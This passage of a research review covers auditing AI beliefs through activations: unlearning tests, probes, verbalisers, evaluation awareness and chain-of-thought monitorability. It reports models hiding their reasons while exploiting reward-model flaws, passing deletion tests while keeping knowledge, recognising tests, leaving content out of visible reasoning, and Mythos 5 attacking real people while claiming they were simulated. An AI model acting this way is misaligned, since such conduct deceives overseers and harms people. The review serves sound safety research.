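The original model knows the fact, so it could supply the answer even if the inserted activations contained nothing about it. A verbaliser that answers from its own memory poses a similar problem. The retained model controls for this, because the original model could just as easily answer from its own knowledge when it receives the retained model's activations.

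Lee and colleagues compared 20 measures, using a benchmark of invented authors and a Llama model with one billion parameters. Their score distinguished models trained on the facts from models that were not, with an AUC of 0.971. The logit lens reached 0.927, and the best output-based measure, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, reached 0.947. None of these models had silenced facts, so the comparison does not directly show how well the score distinguishes silencing from erasure. The score also has a maximum of 1, so it can't detect the excessive suppression that Kaleem found.

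One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored an average of 0.624 on yes-or-no questions, but only 0.049 on biographical details and 0.025 on the 15 questions whose answer was a person's name. The model had stopped giving these answers, but its activations remained almost as informative as before. Fifteen questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that an "I don't know" about a person doesn't prove the fact was erased.

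Unlearning can also affect facts that nobody asked the model to forget. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examines the internals of four models after 12 unlearning methods and separately measures the effects on the targeted content, closely related content and everything else. It sorts the methods by whether they change almost nothing, partly confine their effects to the target, mainly damage related content, or damage the whole model. If unlearning the builder's lawsuit damages related content, the model could also lose true facts about his firm.

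Some researchers hope to predict from activations alone whether a forgotten fact will come back. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) measures how scattered a model's activations are for a concept. Across ten models, activations were less scattered for known entities such as Harry Potter than for invented ones, and the same measure, taken after unlearning, helped predict how robust the forgetting was. With such a prediction, an auditor would not have to attack the model to find out.

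*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) argues that developers should check internal tests of this kind against independent evidence, such as attempts to recover the fact, and should not treat the tests as proof of deletion or train models to pass them. Dingeto's evasive model, which passed the internal test but kept its knowledge, illustrates the danger of training models to pass such tests.

A person who asks a company to erase a fact can state the fact, which removes the hardest part of an audit. But the company must do most of the testing, because outsiders rarely have the weights and only the company is likely to have kept the original model or be able to train another without the person's data. Lee and colleagues found that dropping the retained model barely changed how their method ranked unlearned models, but without it the score no longer measures how close a model has come to full erasure.

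## Beliefs about users, organisations and the model's own situation

A model that learned nothing about a person in training can still form beliefs about them during a conversation. If a user pastes in a letter about the builder's lawsuit, the model will probably associate him with the case until the conversation ends. It may also draw conclusions about the user, such as their age or first language, and about its own situation, such as whether somebody is testing it. The weights contain no record of these beliefs, so an auditor has to read them from the activations for that conversation.

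### Binding traits to people in a text

When a text describes several people, the model must track which trait belongs to whom. Bogdan and Lindsey studied how Qwen3-32B does this in *Slot Machines* (2026). They prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Every description implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the activation from layer 45 of 64 at each full stop.

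Their probe allowed the model to represent the same trait in more than one way. It contained four classifiers, each of which scored all 15 traits from the same activation. The probe then combined the four sets of scores with different weights for each character:

scores for one character = α₁*z*₁ + α₂*z*₂ + α₃*z*₃ + α₄*z*₄,

where each *z* is one classifier's scores and the weights α add up to one. Suppose, using only two classifiers, that the first gives "calm" 6 and "brave" 1, and the second gives them 0 and 5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for Bob, "calm" scores 5.4 and "brave" 1.4. With the weights reversed for Alice, "calm" scores 0.6 and "brave" 4.6. A single activation can thus show that Bob is calm and Alice is brave.

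One probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own sentences, and a second probe did well at identifying the trait of the character described just before. The two probes' weights were nearly uncorrelated (0.11), so the model seems to represent "this person is brave" and "the previous person was brave" in different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

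A second slot could make an audit less precise. If a news report describes a convicted fraudster and then the builder, the activations for the sentences about the builder may also reflect the fraud. A probe trained only on current-entity examples should be mostly unaffected by the fraud information, but a verbaliser might mention fraud without specifying who committed it.

Bogdan and Lindsey used activation patching to test when the model relies on the prior-entity slot. One prompt listed Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, each with a trait, and asked who came after Alice. In a second version, Alice and Carol were swapped, so the right answer was David instead of Bob. The researchers copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first, and the model's answer shifted towards David. Those sentences were identical in both versions, so the shift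 must have come from information in the activations about the previous person.

Questions about one person gave a different result. Alice was tall in one version of a list and funny in another. Copying the activations for her sentence from the first version into the second made the model more likely to say that the list included someone tall. Copying the activations for the next sentence, about Bob, had almost no effect, although a probe could read Alice's trait from them. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character. An auditor who wants to predict what a model will say about Alice should therefore read the activations at the tokens that describe her.

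### Context or memory?

When a chatbot says that the builder lost a lawsuit, it may be repeating a web page it has just retrieved or something it learned in training. The source affects whether he should complain to the page's publisher or to the model's developer. A standard truth probe won't distinguish these sources, because Slocum and colleagues found that such probes score a fact asserted in the prompt much like one implanted by training.

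Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify the source instead. They built examples for three open models of seven to eight billion parameters in four steps:

1. Choose an entity mentioned in a Wikipedia passage.
2. Test in three formats whether the model can name the entity without seeing the passage. If it succeeds even once, count the entity as known.
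3. Delete every mention of a known entity from the passage, so that the model has to name it from memory. Leave an unknown entity in the passage, so that the model has to take the name from there.
4. Have the model complete a sentence with the name, and record its activations as it does so.

Linear probes that combined several layers reached F1 scores of 0.91–0.96, averaged over the two sources. Classifiers that used only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording alone revealed some of the answers but far from all of them.

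A probe trained this way might only detect that an entity is familiar. To check, Brink and colleagues used questions that the model could answer from memory but whose answers were also in the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage, which it would not have done if it detected only familiarity. However, it seems to rely partly on whether the answer appears in the text. When the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.72 and a more flexible probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance.

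Nobody can directly confirm the 87.1% figure, since the model could have used either source. If it is roughly right, models tend to use the text in the prompt even when they learned the answer in training. An auditor studying stored beliefs should then keep documents about the person out of the prompt, because the activations may otherwise reflect those documents more than the training.

### What a model infers about its user

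In some of Bogdan and Lindsey's prompts, the user and the assistant described themselves as well as other characters. The model used the same slots for all of these descriptions and had no separate place for facts about its user. But facts from the user's turns remained readable for longer than facts from the assistant's turns.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes an early attempt by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) to read how a model represents its user. They trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B to identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, chosen partly because these attributes influence decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. The training data consisted of 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations for each attribute. The dashboard showed the probes' readings to the person chatting.

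The probes were right 94–98% of the time, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that this says little about the model. Garg compares a probe with a floor, which is the score that a simple classifier gets from the text alone, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, probes trained to recognise true statements about numbers reached an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same statements reached 0.49. The probes therefore closed (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the text classifier and perfect accuracy. For the user attributes, a classifier that counted short sequences of text scored 0.92–0.98, which left little room for the probes to improve on it.

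The conversations were too easy because whoever played the user was trying to reveal the attribute. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out an internal picture of the user. A harder test is possible with the same kind of data. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on Llama conversations, its accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90, which would leave more room for a probe to outperform it.

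An auditor could also test whether the model uses the attribute. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to conceal the user's gender and wrote 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on it, such as which sex chromosomes the user has. If swapping the direction that a probe reads switched the model's answers to such questions, that would be much better evidence of a user model than a high probe score.

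Later work uses verbalisers, which don't need a list of attributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the output of their natural language autoencoders mentions a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contains hints of it. It is uncertain whether verbalisers work better than asking the model directly, though Bazzani and Mossing's results on bloggers' ages are encouraging.

### An English prompt and a Russian answer

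While preparing Claude Opus 4.6 for release, Anthropic found that early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an autoencoder to the activations from one conversation that ended in a Russian reply. Its descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker.

The descriptions referred to Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word probably did not cause the mistake. They then examined five conversations in which the model switched languages, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it. Mentions of other foreign languages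 stayed near zero, so the autoencoder was not just naming languages at random.

Because the model settled on a language so early and on so little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in its training data. They guessed that somebody had translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers later found such training data.

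This is strong evidence that the descriptions reflected something real, since they led to a specific prediction about data that the researchers had not yet found. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the user was Russian. Counting mentions of a language doesn't distinguish a belief about the user from a plan to answer in that language, and the faulty data could have taught the model either. The difference didn't matter for tracing the fault, but an auditor who listed "the user is Russian" as a belief would need a further test, such as checking whether the model also assumed that the user lived in Russia.

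Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a method that answers questions would probably have missed this, because nobody would have thought to ask whether the model believed an English speaker was Russian. But they knew which conversations to examine because the replies were odd. If a model formed a wrong belief about a user without such a visible sign, an auditor would have much less reason to look for it.

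### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Developers test models before release by putting them in situations where they could misbehave. The results are less informative if a model behaves better because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and, in the published example, never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation was staged. But the autoencoder's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

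Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this against the model's true belief, because nobody can observe it. They instead changed conditions that ought to make the belief more or less likely and tested whether their measurement changed with them. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another model judge the descriptions. A conversation counted as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. They made three comparisons:

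- **Tests and real use.** The measure flagged 4% of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both of the flagged sessions were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** The researchers pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.
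- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts from 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the changes were within the noise.

These results make it likely that the descriptions track something related to tests, but each has another possible explanation. Test questions look different from real requests, so the verbaliser might infer a test from the format even if the target did not. Rewording test questions to look more realistic removes the same formatting clues. Steering avoids this problem by changing the activations directly, but it adds the idea of a test to them, so the verbaliser would probably mention tests whether or not the target believed it was in one.

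The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly indicating a test, about 5% of conversations would have at least one false indication among their 50 descriptions. Sampling can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion more often than the measure detected it, apparently because the suspicion took up only a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

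A simpler option is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. However, the question may prompt the model to work out something it had not considered before, and the model may answer dishonestly.

Another of their experiments tested whether a belief of this kind affects behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors at a single token increased the share of odd answers, and did so more than adding a random vector. The descriptions had therefore captured something that influenced the answer.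 But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

Anthropic now reports a related measure for new models. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with access to internals found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the model would act worse outside a test.

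### Directions that depend on their prompts

Comparisons between models are particularly risky when they rely on a single direction. A common way to build one for test awareness is to subtract one average activation from another:

*v* = average over prompts that announce a test − average over prompts that suggest ordinary use.

The model's score is how well *v* separates new examples of the two kinds. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then paired each of the first six with each of the second around identical tasks. This produced 36 directions for each model.

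Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models score higher. Noël reproduced both results with four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters by keeping the announcement of the test fixed and changing only the wording for ordinary use. This moved the correlation between size and score from −0.82 to 0.94. Across the whole experiment, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

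The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For directions built with different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. Noël estimates that a comparison based on one pair of wordings has a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test questions would raise this to only 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

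Some of the published scores also reflect the format of the examples. The test examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the non-test examples are real user requests, so even a direction with no information about testing reproduces a substantial part of each score.

Models may still represent being tested, despite Noël's results. The results also affect other audits, because researchers build directions for truthfulness and refusal in the same way. An auditor who builds a direction for "the user is wealthy" or "this company is dishonest" from one pair of prompts may mostly be measuring the wording of those prompts. The auditor can check how much the reading depends on wording by repeating it with directions built from many different wordings.

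### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The Haiku model that had learned about an invented Oxford study was part of a larger experiment. The study described 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They ranged from harmless ones, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide its reasons.

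Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate what was wrong with the model. They varied which tools the agent could use: conversation with the model, a search of the training data, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. The agent succeeded only if its report went beyond identifying the model's odd habits and established that the model knew they exploited documented flaws in reward models.

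Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that labelled this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

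The autoencoder helped agents explain the habits they found by uncovering one important belief, but it did not significantly increase the number they found. It gave no benefit to agents that could search just the documents from the first stage of training, because they found the invented study almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

The verbaliser's own knowledge of the study probably helped here. The choice of layer also mattered. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though it often mentioned specific habits.

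### How far visible reasoning can be relied on

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can read it without access to activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. Its follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

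凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

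Working out that a user is a teenager, or that a situation is a test, probably takes far less computation than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem. A model could therefore reach such a conclusion without writing it down, so its absence from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that the model has not reached it. OpenAI expects this problem to grow. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it writes. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

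Reasoning that mentions a belief can also be misleading. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

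The model's reasoning and its answers therefore point to opposite beliefs about the same people. It may have held different beliefs in the two settings, or its reasoning may have been an excuse for something it was going to do anyway. Activations from the moment of the attack might help decide between these explanations, but only if the measure of "these people are real" had already been checked in other situations.

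### Companies, governments and the developer

Similar methods could show what a model believes about an organisation, including the company that built it. Hernandez and colleagues tried to decode the names of companies' chief executives and almost never succeeded, while Casademunt and colleagues used mainly prompting to recover facts that the Chinese government censors. Neither study tried to list everything a model associates with one company or government. The Haiku audit came closer to an open-ended search, but the belief it uncovered was about reward models.

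A model's beliefs about its own developer would be especially hard to interpret. The developer decides how to train the model to talk about the company, so a favourable answer might reflect that training more than what the model learned from news reports. An auditor could give the model the same complaint about its developer and about a competitor, as a control, then compare its advice and activations. The auditor would also need to vary the setting, since the model may respond differently to a prompt that resembles a loyalty test than to a customer's request for help.

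### Who can look inside

Reading activations requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Chen and colleagues used a Llama model because its developer had released the weights. Someone who uses a closed model can ask it what it has inferred about them, but cannot run a probe to check the answer.

The same restriction keeps researchers from studying some of the most capable models. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B did little better than chance at understanding sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food," which attach two people to one word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded. They may have a better way of binding traits to people, but Bogdan and Lindsey tested closed models only through their outputs and could not identify it. Their two-slot account may therefore not fully apply to the models most people use.

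Even with access to a model's internals, these audits would be hard to run routinely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and several autoencoders for open models, but the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors of long conversations have to choose which parts to read. A company could run probes that need little compute on every conversation and show users the results without releasing its model's weights, much as the 2024 dashboard did. Users would then have to trust the company's choice of probes and its claims about their accuracy.
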